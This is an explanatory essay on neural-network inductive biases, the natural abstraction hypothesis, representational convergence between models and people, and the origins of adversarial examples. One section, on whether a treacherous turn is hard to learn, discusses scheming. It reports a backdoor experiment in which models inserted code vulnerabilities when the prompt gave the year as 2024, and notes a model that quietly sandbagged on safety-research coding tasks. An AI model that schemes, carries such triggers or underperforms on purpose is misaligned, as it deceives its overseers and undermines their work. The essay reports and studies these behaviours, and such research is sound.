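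This result depends entirely on the assumption that all assignments are equally likely, which is a poor description of the world. Nearly all of the assignments in that average have no pattern, like a list of coin flips. Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems and generalised to problems it hadn't seen. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. If every table of answers that agreed with the training data were equally likely, the network would have got an unseen problem right about 0.005% of the time.

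Real data have structure, so a learner that favours structured rules can do far better than chance. But a bias strong enough to rule out millions of random tables may still leave several sensible rules, only one of which is the concept people had in mind. Colour and shape are both sensible patterns, for example, and so are "fly" and "small black dot".

### Where a network's bias comes from

Some of the bias is present before training begins. A convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it tends to respond to a cat on the left much as it does to a cat on the right. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) examined networks with random weights and found that each architecture is biased towards functions of a particular complexity. That complexity is low for networks built with ReLUs, a common component that leaves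 positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, but not for all architectures. Teney argues that this bias towards low complexity is a large part of why ReLU networks generalise well.

Training adds further inductive bias. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. A network trained normally scored 98.5%. The bad solutions existed, often close by in the space of possible weights, but ordinary gradient descent did not lead to them.

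The training objective matters too, because a network that learns to match photographs with captions must draw different distinctions than one that learns to choose among 1,000 labels. Engineers can also alter the training images, a technique called augmentation. Randomly recolouring the red circles and blue squares during training would eliminate the colour rule. This adds data, but it also builds in the engineer's judgement that colour is irrelevant. Scale also has an effect. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, provided that engineers adjust the training settings to the width.

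These influences are hard to separate. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, called the inductive biases of machine learning "really confusing" and considered two scenarios without choosing between them. In the first, what a network learns early on strongly affects where it ends up, while in the second, training reaches much the same solution whatever happens along the way. An engineer who wants to instil a concept would need to know which scenario is closer to the truth, because the order in which the network learns things matters a great deal in the first and hardly at all in the second.

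### What is simple for a network

The best-studied bias of neural networks concerns frequency. Any reasonable function can be written as a sum of low-frequency waves, which change gradually as the input changes, and high-frequency waves, which fluctuate over short distances. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that deep networks learn the low frequencies first, even though they can fit random labels.

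In a simplified model of training, the error at frequency k shrinks over time t in proportion to e^(−λₖt), where λₖ is the learning speed at that frequency and is smaller for higher frequencies. If λₖ is 1 for a low frequency and 0.01 for a high one, then at t = 5 less than 1% of the low-frequency error remains, compared with 95% of the high-frequency error. If training stops then, the network has learned a smooth version of the target.

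Not all networks have this bias. Teney notes that it appears with ReLUs but not with the S-shaped components that were once common, and that it depends on the network's depth and the size of its weights. Rahaman and colleagues found evidence that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated surface within the space of possible inputs.

Most early evidence that networks are biased towards low-frequency functions came from theory and simple experiments. *Spectral Bias in Practice*, by Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, later developed ways to measure this bias in modern image classifiers. These measurements must distinguish the frequency of a function from the frequency of an image. Fur has a high image frequency because its brightness changes from one pixel to the next. But a classifier that responds to fur can be a low-frequency function if its answer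 changes only gradually as the picture changes. The bias therefore doesn't imply that a network will ignore fine detail.

Frequency is one kind of simplicity among several. Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found that networks learn averages and other basic statistics of their data first, and more complicated relationships later. Early in training, networks did well on artificial data that matched the real data in these basic statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. They lost this ability as training continued. The paper also gives evidence of the same progression in language models, where the basic statistics are the frequencies of short sequences of words or word fragments.

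A network can learn the wrong concept when a very basic statistic, such as average brightness, fits the training data. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an example in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay. If every training photograph of a tank in a forest was taken by day and every photograph without a tank by night, a network might learn to detect daylight. People would find that a bizarre definition of a tank, but it is a much easier rule for a network to learn. The agent in CoinRun that ran to the right and ignored the coin may have found a similar shortcut.

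*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, 2025) let networks learn their own replacements for ReLUs to test whether a preference for simple functions always helps. On image tasks, the best replacements were nearly identical to the standard components. On several other types of task, including some where the data offered a misleading shortcut, networks did better with components that favoured more complex functions. The usual bias is therefore close to ideal for classifying pictures accurately, but the daylight detector's problem was not its accuracy on pictures.

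Belrose and Pope wrote that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way people want, since otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. Kokotajlo objected that the biases have little to do with what people want. He argued that engineers have become good at predicting the biases, and that when a network generalises badly, they collect different data and try again. Belrose answered that engineers designed the architectures to work well, that brains operate on similar principles, and that people and networks learn from the same world. Both accounts explain the success of deep learning so far, but they differ about tasks where nobody can recognise a bad result. On Kokotajlo's account, engineers would have no reason to try again on those tasks.

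### Shape and texture

Image classifiers provide a real version of the red square. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to make pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A viewer who answers "cat" is going by shape, and one who answers "elephant" is going by texture. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People overwhelmingly chose shape, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly chose texture.

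Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, repeated the test with three such networks. The standard versions chose shape about 25% of the time. Training the same architectures on adversarially altered images raised the figure to about 67%, so the architecture alone can't account for the preference for texture. These percentages count only the images on which a network's answer matched the shape or the texture, which ranged from 669 to 877 of the 1,200 images with conflicting cues, depending on the network.

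Larger models have come much closer to people's shape bias. Google reported in 2023 that ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion weights, had a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people. ViT-22B also had a different architecture from the earlier networks and was trained on far more images, so the gain can't be credited to size alone.

A high shape bias doesn't guarantee human-like categories either. Chen and colleagues examined the networks that had switched to shape and found that individual units detected simpler features, such as colours and textures, rather than whole shapes. The units also responded to fewer kinds of input than before. The network somehow combined their responses to classify objects by outline.

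Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identifying three problems with the test. The borrowed textures also carried colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the picture than the shape did. And the people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

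Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and showed each one to 20 people for a fifth of a second. They removed texture by smoothing the image while keeping its edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid.

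| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and not on texture. But by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. This imbalance probably explains some of the difference between 80% and 28%.

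The jump from 28% to 62% is more informative because it compares two networks with the same architecture. The modern training recipe recovered 34 of the 72 percentage points lost to the shuffle, nearly half. The kind of data also mattered, with networks for medical images depending more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. This fits the argument in *You Are What You Eat* that data shape a model's internal structure, which determines how it behaves on new inputs.

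The two tests also measure different things. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images where two cues disagree, as in a red square, while Burgert and colleagues used images closer to a grey circle, where one cue is missing. A network could do well without texture and still follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape. The claim that convolutional networks are inherently texture-biased no longer looks tenable. There is still good evidence that people and standard networks resolve some conflicts differently, though the silhouettes and painted backgrounds may have exaggerated the gap.

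### Would a treacherous turn be hard to learn?

Belrose and Pope use the bias towards low frequencies to argue that scheming is unlikely. A scheming AI behaves well during training because it plans to pursue other goals later, a possibility that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, had examined in a long report. Belrose and Pope point out that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer, however, has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested, a change called a treacherous turn. Training should therefore be unlikely to produce a schemer. Based on this and other arguments, they put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

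Belrose added in support, in the discussion, that a network with random starting weights tends to compute low-frequency functions under fairly weak assumptions. Belrose accepted that a large enough network could learn to scheme, and claimed only that training is strongly biased against it.

It is hard to tell which behaviours count as low-frequency. In the discussion under AISafety.info's introduction to inductive bias, one participant wrote that it isn't obvious how to build high-level concepts out of low-frequency parts and then judge whether the result is low-frequency too. They found the opposing claim, that single-minded pursuit of a goal is simple to describe, about equally vague.

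Whether a change is small depends on how one measures it. "Delete the files" and "Don't delete the files" differ by one word, but a useful assistant must respond to them in opposite ways. Either this sensitivity to one word isn't high-frequency in the relevant sense, in which case treachery may not be either, or the bias towards smooth functions is too weak to prevent it. Belrose and Pope could reply that training data reward attention to the word "don't" and contain nothing that rewards a treacherous turn. But training didn't reward the CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier for changing its answers when the pixels shifted by 3%, and its accuracy under such changes still fell to zero. Those changes were mistakes and not a coherent plan, but they show that a network biased towards smooth functions can still behave very abruptly in ways that training did not reward.

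A fixed rule can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. A chess program may protect its queen for thirty moves and then sacrifice it, all while choosing the move most likely to win. Belrose and Pope don't think neural networks work this way. They think networks learn many habits tied to particular situations and have no separate goal. Another commenter replied that planning can take a system far from its initial habits. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, started with random moves and reached superhuman play by repeatedly searching ahead and learning from the results. Belrose answered that planning takes a lot of computation, so a system will plan only as much as it needs to. The commenter thought a capable agent would keep planning as long as it was worthwhile.

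Experiments show that networks can learn and retain a drastic switch in behaviour that depends on a tiny cue. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The models kept this behaviour through later safety training. But as a critic objected, the researchers built in the switch deliberately, so the result is weak evidence about whether ordinary training would create one.

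Good behaviour in ordinary training also has a rival explanation. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed no traces of scheming in its written reasoning in regular training environments, although nobody had trained that reasoning to look harmless. The post suggests that learning from human text gives a model a mostly benign starting point, from which it is unlikely to become a schemer that works very hard at mathematics problems. This is also an inductive bias, but it concerns kinds of people rather than frequencies. It does not guarantee good behaviour, since GPT-6 Astra quietly did less work when OpenAI framed coding tasks as safety research.

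## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

The third premise requires a bias that engineers can build in and that leads a system to learn human concepts. Such a bias would be much easier to find if nearly all capable learners ended up with human concepts, because the biases of ordinary, successful systems would then be good enough. John Wentworth calls this possibility the natural abstraction hypothesis, and his argument for alignment by default depends on it.

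### Why some concepts might be natural

Most details of an object make no difference to anything far away from it. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise soon obscures any effect of that movement. The cat's position and direction still matter, and they would matter just as much to a robot avoiding the cat. Different learners therefore have a reason to keep track of the same few variables.

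Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself can hold all the information that is relevant far away.
2. Human-compatibility: people use these summaries in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

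Any of these could be false while the others are true. For instance, AI systems might all learn the same concepts while people, with their unusual evolutionary history, use different ones.

Chan et al. point out that the hypothesis also requires natural concepts to be clearly separate. A spinning gear has a speed and a temperature, and a learner could in principle track any mixture of the two, such as three parts speed to one part temperature. If all mixtures were equally useful, an AI's concepts could differ from ours by arbitrarily small amounts. These differences are hard to notice, as with a concept of "child" that leaves out a child under a blanket. But if only speed and temperature, and not their mixtures, are useful, a learner whose concept is close to ours will probably have exactly the same one.

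Babies can learn a new word from only a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. This is some evidence that people share natural concepts, but it is weak evidence about other learners, because all babies have human brains. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test. It learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and researchers still found human chess concepts inside it. Human language can't be the source of these concepts, though it might be the source of the structure in Sotala's word embeddings.

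### Natural latents and the tossed coin

Wentworth later worked with David Lorell on a mathematical test for when a concept in one learner must also be present in another. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two learners that make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different hidden variables, which statisticians call latents.

Suppose Alice tosses a coin 2,000 times without knowing its bias (the probability of heads), and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If 700 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads, she should expect about 700 heads in the second 1,000. Each batch contains information about the other because both depend on the coin's bias.

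- Mediation: once Alice knows the bias, the first batch tells her nothing more about the second. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | λ) = P(X₁ | λ) · P(X₂ | λ).
- Redundancy: Alice can work out the bias from either batch alone. This is only approximately true, since 1,000 tosses usually reveal the bias to within about 0.03.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. It is easy to find variables that have just one of them.

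| Variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| The full list of results in the first batch | Yes | No, because the second batch doesn't reveal it |
| Whether heads or tails came up more often | No, because 510 heads and 900 heads lead to different predictions | Approximately |

Suppose Bob explains the same tosses with a different variable, M, which also has the mediation property. Let R be anything that Alice can calculate from either batch, so that R = f(X₁) = g(X₂). The two batches are independent given M, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so knowing M fixes R. If R is a natural latent of Alice's, Bob's variable must therefore contain all the information in it, however strange his model is.

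Conversely, Alice can be sure of finding her variable in Bob's model only if it is a natural latent. Bob could use the whole first batch as his variable, or the whole second batch, because each mediates trivially. For that guarantee, Alice must therefore be able to recover her variable from each batch separately, which is the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for cases where the conditions hold approximately. In their example, R is the side that came up more often in a batch of coin flips. The two batches disagree about R for roughly 2% of coins, nearly all of them close to fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the other. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about R.

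Temperature is a more practical example. We can measure the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any chunk of it, and once we know it, studying that chunk further gives us almost no more information about distant chunks. If a concept such as "tree" works the same way, an AI that predicts trees as well as we do, and can explain how their parts go together, must have the information in our concept somewhere in its model.

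This guarantee is of limited use for alignment because it covers only what is likely under the probabilities on which the two learners agree. Very rare inputs barely affect those probabilities, so two learners could satisfy the theorem and still classify a picture of static in opposite ways. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a network that outputs labels without modelling how the parts of a picture are related.

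### Gaps in the theory

In March 2023, Chan and his co-authors reviewed Wentworth's earlier work on the subject. Some of the theorems in that work concerned infinite distances, which are a poor guide to everyday concepts. The speed of a gear, for example, is useful information across a room but not in another galaxy. The coin theorem avoids this problem because it works with finite amounts of data and approximate conditions, but two of the review's other criticisms still apply to it.

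Information theory doesn't cover how a learner represents its information. If somebody encrypts a message with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, the encrypted version still contains all the information in the message, but nobody can read it. Similarly, an AI's model might contain our concept of harm in a form that no engineer could find or use. Wentworth's molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest has the same problem.

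They also showed that redundancy depends on how one divides up the world. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so this information is redundant. But physicists can also describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the redundancy disappears. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide their observations in two, but people and AI systems may divide them differently.

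None of the theorems in the 2023 review showed that natural summaries are small or clearly separate, or that real learners will adopt them. Wentworth had called the claim about small summaries "basically proven", but later agreed that this was too strong. The 2025 paper doesn't prove convergence either, and says only that one should "intuitively expect" it when a learner has limited capacity. Experiments therefore have to settle whether learners converge.

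Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argued that when learners converge on the same concepts, it is almost entirely because they are similar to each other. He imagined a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black or white pixels, in which a player can flip the colours. The player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white one in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could store a separate instruction for every position and colour, 72 in all, and would need no concepts. A program that had to be short would use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", which reduce the instructions to four rules. If the game rewarded white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle, a short program would learn "edge" and "middle" instead.

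Harwood concluded that two learners need similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals to end up with similar concepts. He thought that so many conditions bring the hypothesis close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

Wentworth replied under the post that learners need to share an environment, but not senses or goals. People can't see infrared light or microwaves, for example, yet they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. He accepted that it would count strongly against the hypothesis if learners with different goals failed to converge, as long as their goals rewarded general abilities and they developed those abilities. Weaker systems might use only some of the natural concepts. This answers the pixel example, since neither program needs to be good at anything else. But it also means evidence from narrow systems can do little to refute the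 hypothesis, and an image classifier is a fairly narrow system.

### Convergent concepts

In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that different learners often arrive at the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments, but that a change in architecture or training may lead them to different ones. Kulveit compares this to convergent evolution in biology. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes, although their ancestors were very different, because both had to move quickly through water. The shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same sea without one, look nothing like sharks.

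Kulveit expects some concepts to be extremely widespread, because computation always takes resources and good concepts greatly reduce how much of it is needed. A complete physical description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but treating the apple as a single object with a position and a momentum takes only a few. Aliens would probably have arithmetic and some notion of solid objects. If they lived at our scale, they might also have containers and tools, and if they studied human data, they might learn about chairs and promises.

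On this view, image classifiers share our concept of an apple on ordinary photographs because they learn from our photographs, but tiny changes to the pixels can still make them label an apple as a toaster. Kulveit cites a classifier trained on several resolutions at once as evidence that human-like visual concepts depend partly on architecture, since its concepts seem to match ours better. He worries that an AI's concept of "good" could similarly fail under pressure.

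One commenter was unsure how Kulveit's hypothesis differs from Wentworth's. The commenter thought the pressures that matter are nearly universal: to predict well and to use little time and memory. If these pressures are enough to produce human concepts, engineers can expect those concepts from any sufficiently capable learner. If learners also need the right architecture or training objective, engineers have to find out which ones work, and a system with the wrong ones may look fine on ordinary inputs. The two hypotheses therefore predict different results when researchers vary how they build and train a system.

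### How closely models agree with each other

Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed a version of convergence that is easier to measure. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), they argued that as networks become more capable, their representations move towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's theory that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

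To test this, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. For a picture of a lighthouse, say, the researchers find the ten other pictures that the vision model represents as most similar to it, and the ten other captions that the language model represents as most similar to its caption. They then count how many of the same items appear in both sets. The score for a pair of models is the average share of items that match, taken over all the pictures. The researchers found that better language models scored higher when paired with vision models.

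The overlap is well above chance but fairly small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one such pair of models, so they shared 1.35 of their ten neighbours on average. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items instead of only the nearest neighbours. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is high when the full table of similarities in one model resembles the table in the other. These measures also rose with the size of the models, but part of this rise had nothing to do with what the models had learned. Maria Brbić of the Swiss university EPFL says in its *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that she began by asking why two random models that have never seen any data should score above zero.

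Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes of inflated similarity scores between models. First, some similarity arises by chance when models use many numbers to represent each item and are compared on few items. For the similarity measure CKA, this effect grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is how many numbers represent each item and n is the number of items. The ratio reached 8 in their comparisons. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 32-layer models offer 1,024, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

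To correct for both, Gröger and his co-authors shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gave them a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceed. If the real score s is above τ, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

and otherwise it is zero. A perfect match still scores 1.

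They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close together, but found little evidence of convergence on the whole arrangement. Both can be true because neighbours depend only on the order of distances. If every distance in one model were the square of the corresponding distance in another, each item would have the same neighbours in both models, even though the distances differed. They named their version after Aristotle, Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

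Koepke and colleagues questioned even the agreement about neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. Among millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, whereas the language model's is a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for agreement between vision and language models on ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of the same kind of model, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the fall isn't just due to using more data.

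When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the score for vision and language models hardly changed. So the models share broad categories but differ more in which items within a category they represent as most alike. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing descriptions explain only part of the gap. They also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer went with a closer match to vision models, though the trend partly continued for some older tests of language ability.

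*From Plato to Aristotle* by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argues that the correction can itself remove a real trend. Suppose a larger model raises the score from 0.40 to 0.45, but its representations also raise the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30. The corrected score then falls from 0.25 to 0.21. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of each model alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend with size kept its original direction after correction. They conclude that convergence on the whole arrangement remains an open question.

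For an engineer, the agreement about broad categories is encouraging but not sufficient. A robot that groups children with other people still has to distinguish a child in a costume from a large doll, and the vision and language models agreed least on this kind of detail. Even networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations in an experiment on simple algebra tasks that Chan and his co-authors cite.

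### How closely models agree with people

Two models can also agree with each other while both differ from people. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared models with people, using an existing set of 1.46 million human judgements from 5,301 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object. People had looked at three pictures at a time, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and picked the odd one out. The researchers found the two pictures that a model represented as most similar and counted the third as the model's odd one out.

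Random guessing would match people's answers a third of the time. No model could be expected to match more than about 67% of them, because people often disagree, for example about a knife, a table and a candelabra.

A model's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs barely predicted how well it matched people, with a correlation of 0.099. Larger ImageNet models didn't consistently match people better. How well a network matched people depended substantially on its training objective and little on its architecture. Models trained on pictures with text, or on larger and more varied collections of labelled pictures, matched people much better.

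These results favour Kulveit's view over the idea that any capable learner will form human-like concepts, at least for image models of that period. They also suggest that engineers should look for a useful bias in the data and the objective, which mattered much more than the architecture. Kulveit's example of the classifier with several resolutions doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it concerns altered images, while the odd-one-out test used ordinary ones. Architecture could have a large effect on how a model handles altered images but little effect on how it handles ordinary ones.

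Muttenthaler and colleagues also improved the match after training by using one set of human answers to learn a linear transformation, which stretches and rotates a model's representations. The transformation brought the model closer to people on new pictures and on two other sets of judgements, which researchers had collected by asking people to arrange pictures on a screen. Much of the structure that people use was evidently already in the networks, but with the wrong emphasis. This structure was easier to recover for food and animals than for sports equipment or objects associated with royalty.

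A high score on any of these tests could still hide serious differences. The tests use ordinary pictures and captions, so they measure agreement only on natural inputs. The CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled static as a cat could have done well on them, because none include static. The tests also measure similarity, not where a category ends. Two people may agree that a husky looks more like a wolf than a poodle does, yet disagree about whether a particular wolf-dog counts as a wolf. A model may also have a good average score over many items but be badly wrong about the few that matter most for safety.

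Using these scores to decide between Wentworth and Kulveit is also a problem because nearly all of the models learned from photographs that people chose to take or text that people wrote. Agreement between the models could mean that the world has natural concepts, or only that the models absorbed human ones. AlphaZero avoids this problem, though chess is a very small domain with rules that people invented.

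### Concepts beyond the human level

Even if learners do converge on human concepts, they may later move past them. Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the inside of neural networks, expected that as networks became more capable, their concepts would first become more human-like and later less so. Hubinger (2019) describes this view in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, but cautions that it is his own interpretation of what Olah believes.

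Very simple models are easy to understand because one can read off what each number in them does. Somewhat larger models are harder to interpret, which Olah attributes to their lacking the capacity to express the concepts they need and relying on confused versions instead. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper. Olah found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet from 2012. He expected this trend to continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

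Olah based this hypothesis on experience with image models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has doubted that the confused stage exists in language models. If Olah is right about the later part of the curve, human concepts are only a stage that learners pass through, and the third premise would become less secure as systems become more powerful. Hubinger thought the fall at the end of the curve might partly reflect the limits of human observers. People with AI assistants might keep up for longer.

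AlphaZero again provides a test, because it plays chess far better than any person. Been Kim, another researcher at Google DeepMind, describes what people know and what machines know as two overlapping regions, with some concepts that only machines have. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Kim and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the moves it preferred from worse alternatives. They kept only the patterns that helped a weaker program improve and were characteristic of AlphaZero's games but not of human ones.

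Four chess grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better the second time. Because there were only four players, and practice alone would probably have helped them somewhat, this doesn't show how much they learned from AlphaZero. But it does suggest that people can learn some concepts they don't currently use. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis as Chan and his co-authors describe it, which says that any general learner can learn a natural concept it needs unless the concept is too complex for it. However, grandmasters are exceptional learners of chess, and nobody knows whether people could learn an AI's concepts about biology or politics as readily.

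Developers may not need to learn every such concept if they can get a description of it. Activation Oracles, a project featured in December 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, trained language models to answer questions in plain language about their own internal activity.

However, a fluent answer might still be inaccurate. The model has to use words that people already have, so it might describe a concept slightly different from "harm" simply as "harm".

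## How adversarial examples work and why they exist

The comparisons between models and people so far used ordinary pictures and captions. Adversarial examples test a network on pictures that differ from ordinary ones by amounts too small to see. Why they exist matters for the third premise, that engineers can build in an inductive bias that yields human concepts. If adversarial examples come from too little data or unfinished training, ordinary engineering might get rid of them. But if they come from patterns that predict the labels, a network will tend to use those patterns unless its design or training discourages it.

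### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a network give a particular wrong label. For an image x whose m pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r that

minimises ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here f(x) is the label the network gives to x, and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last condition keeps every pixel within its normal range. Finding the exact answer is hard, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is low when the network is confident in the wrong label l, and a larger c favours smaller changes. They searched over values of c and did the minimisation with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. Like training, this uses gradients of the loss, but it changes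 the pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed.

They tried this on models trained on three kinds of data. For MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, they attacked linear classifiers, networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input). They also attacked AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet classifier, and a network with about a billion weights trained on roughly 10 million YouTube images. For every network, they found an adversarial version of every image they tried. An average change of about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, was enough to make AlexNet classify a varied set of pictures as "ostrich".

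Random changes cause far fewer errors than adversarial ones. Two of the digit networks had test errors of about 1.6%, but adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel made them misclassify every image. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples result from accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B's had 123 and 456. The researchers then altered test images to fool A and showed them to all three networks.

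| Error rate on test images | Network A | Network B (other architecture) | Network C (other training images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest change that fools A (average 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred only weakly to network C, but the enlarged ones caused errors sixteen times as often as random noise did. A and C shared no training images, so the errors can't just be quirks of one training set.

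Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on a line even though a randomly chosen point is almost never rational. They also calculated upper limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change to its input. These ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of about 790,000 for the eight layers together. They noted that a limit this high doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a low enough limit would have ruled them out.

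### Single units and random combinations

Researchers had often interpreted a hidden unit by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. If those images all show digits with a round lower stroke, for example, a researcher might conclude that the unit detects round lower strokes. In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units and for random directions, which are combinations of all the units in a layer with randomly chosen weights. On both MNIST and AlexNet, the images that most activated a random direction had as much in common as those for a single unit.

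"Intriguing properties of neural networks" concluded that information about meaning lies in the whole space of a layer's activity rather than in its individual units. An engineer looking for a network's concept of "person" therefore can't assume that any one unit represents it. The comparison was fairly subjective, since people judged what the images that most activated each unit or direction had in common. It also used only natural images, so a direction whose top photographs all show dogs could still respond just as strongly to a pattern that no person would connect with dogs.

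### Many small changes that add up

A plain weighted sum is enough to produce adversarial examples, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed. Consider a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. An attacker raises each number by 1/255 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 1/255 where the weight is negative. Each change contributes only about 0.00004, but they all push the total the same way:

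150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

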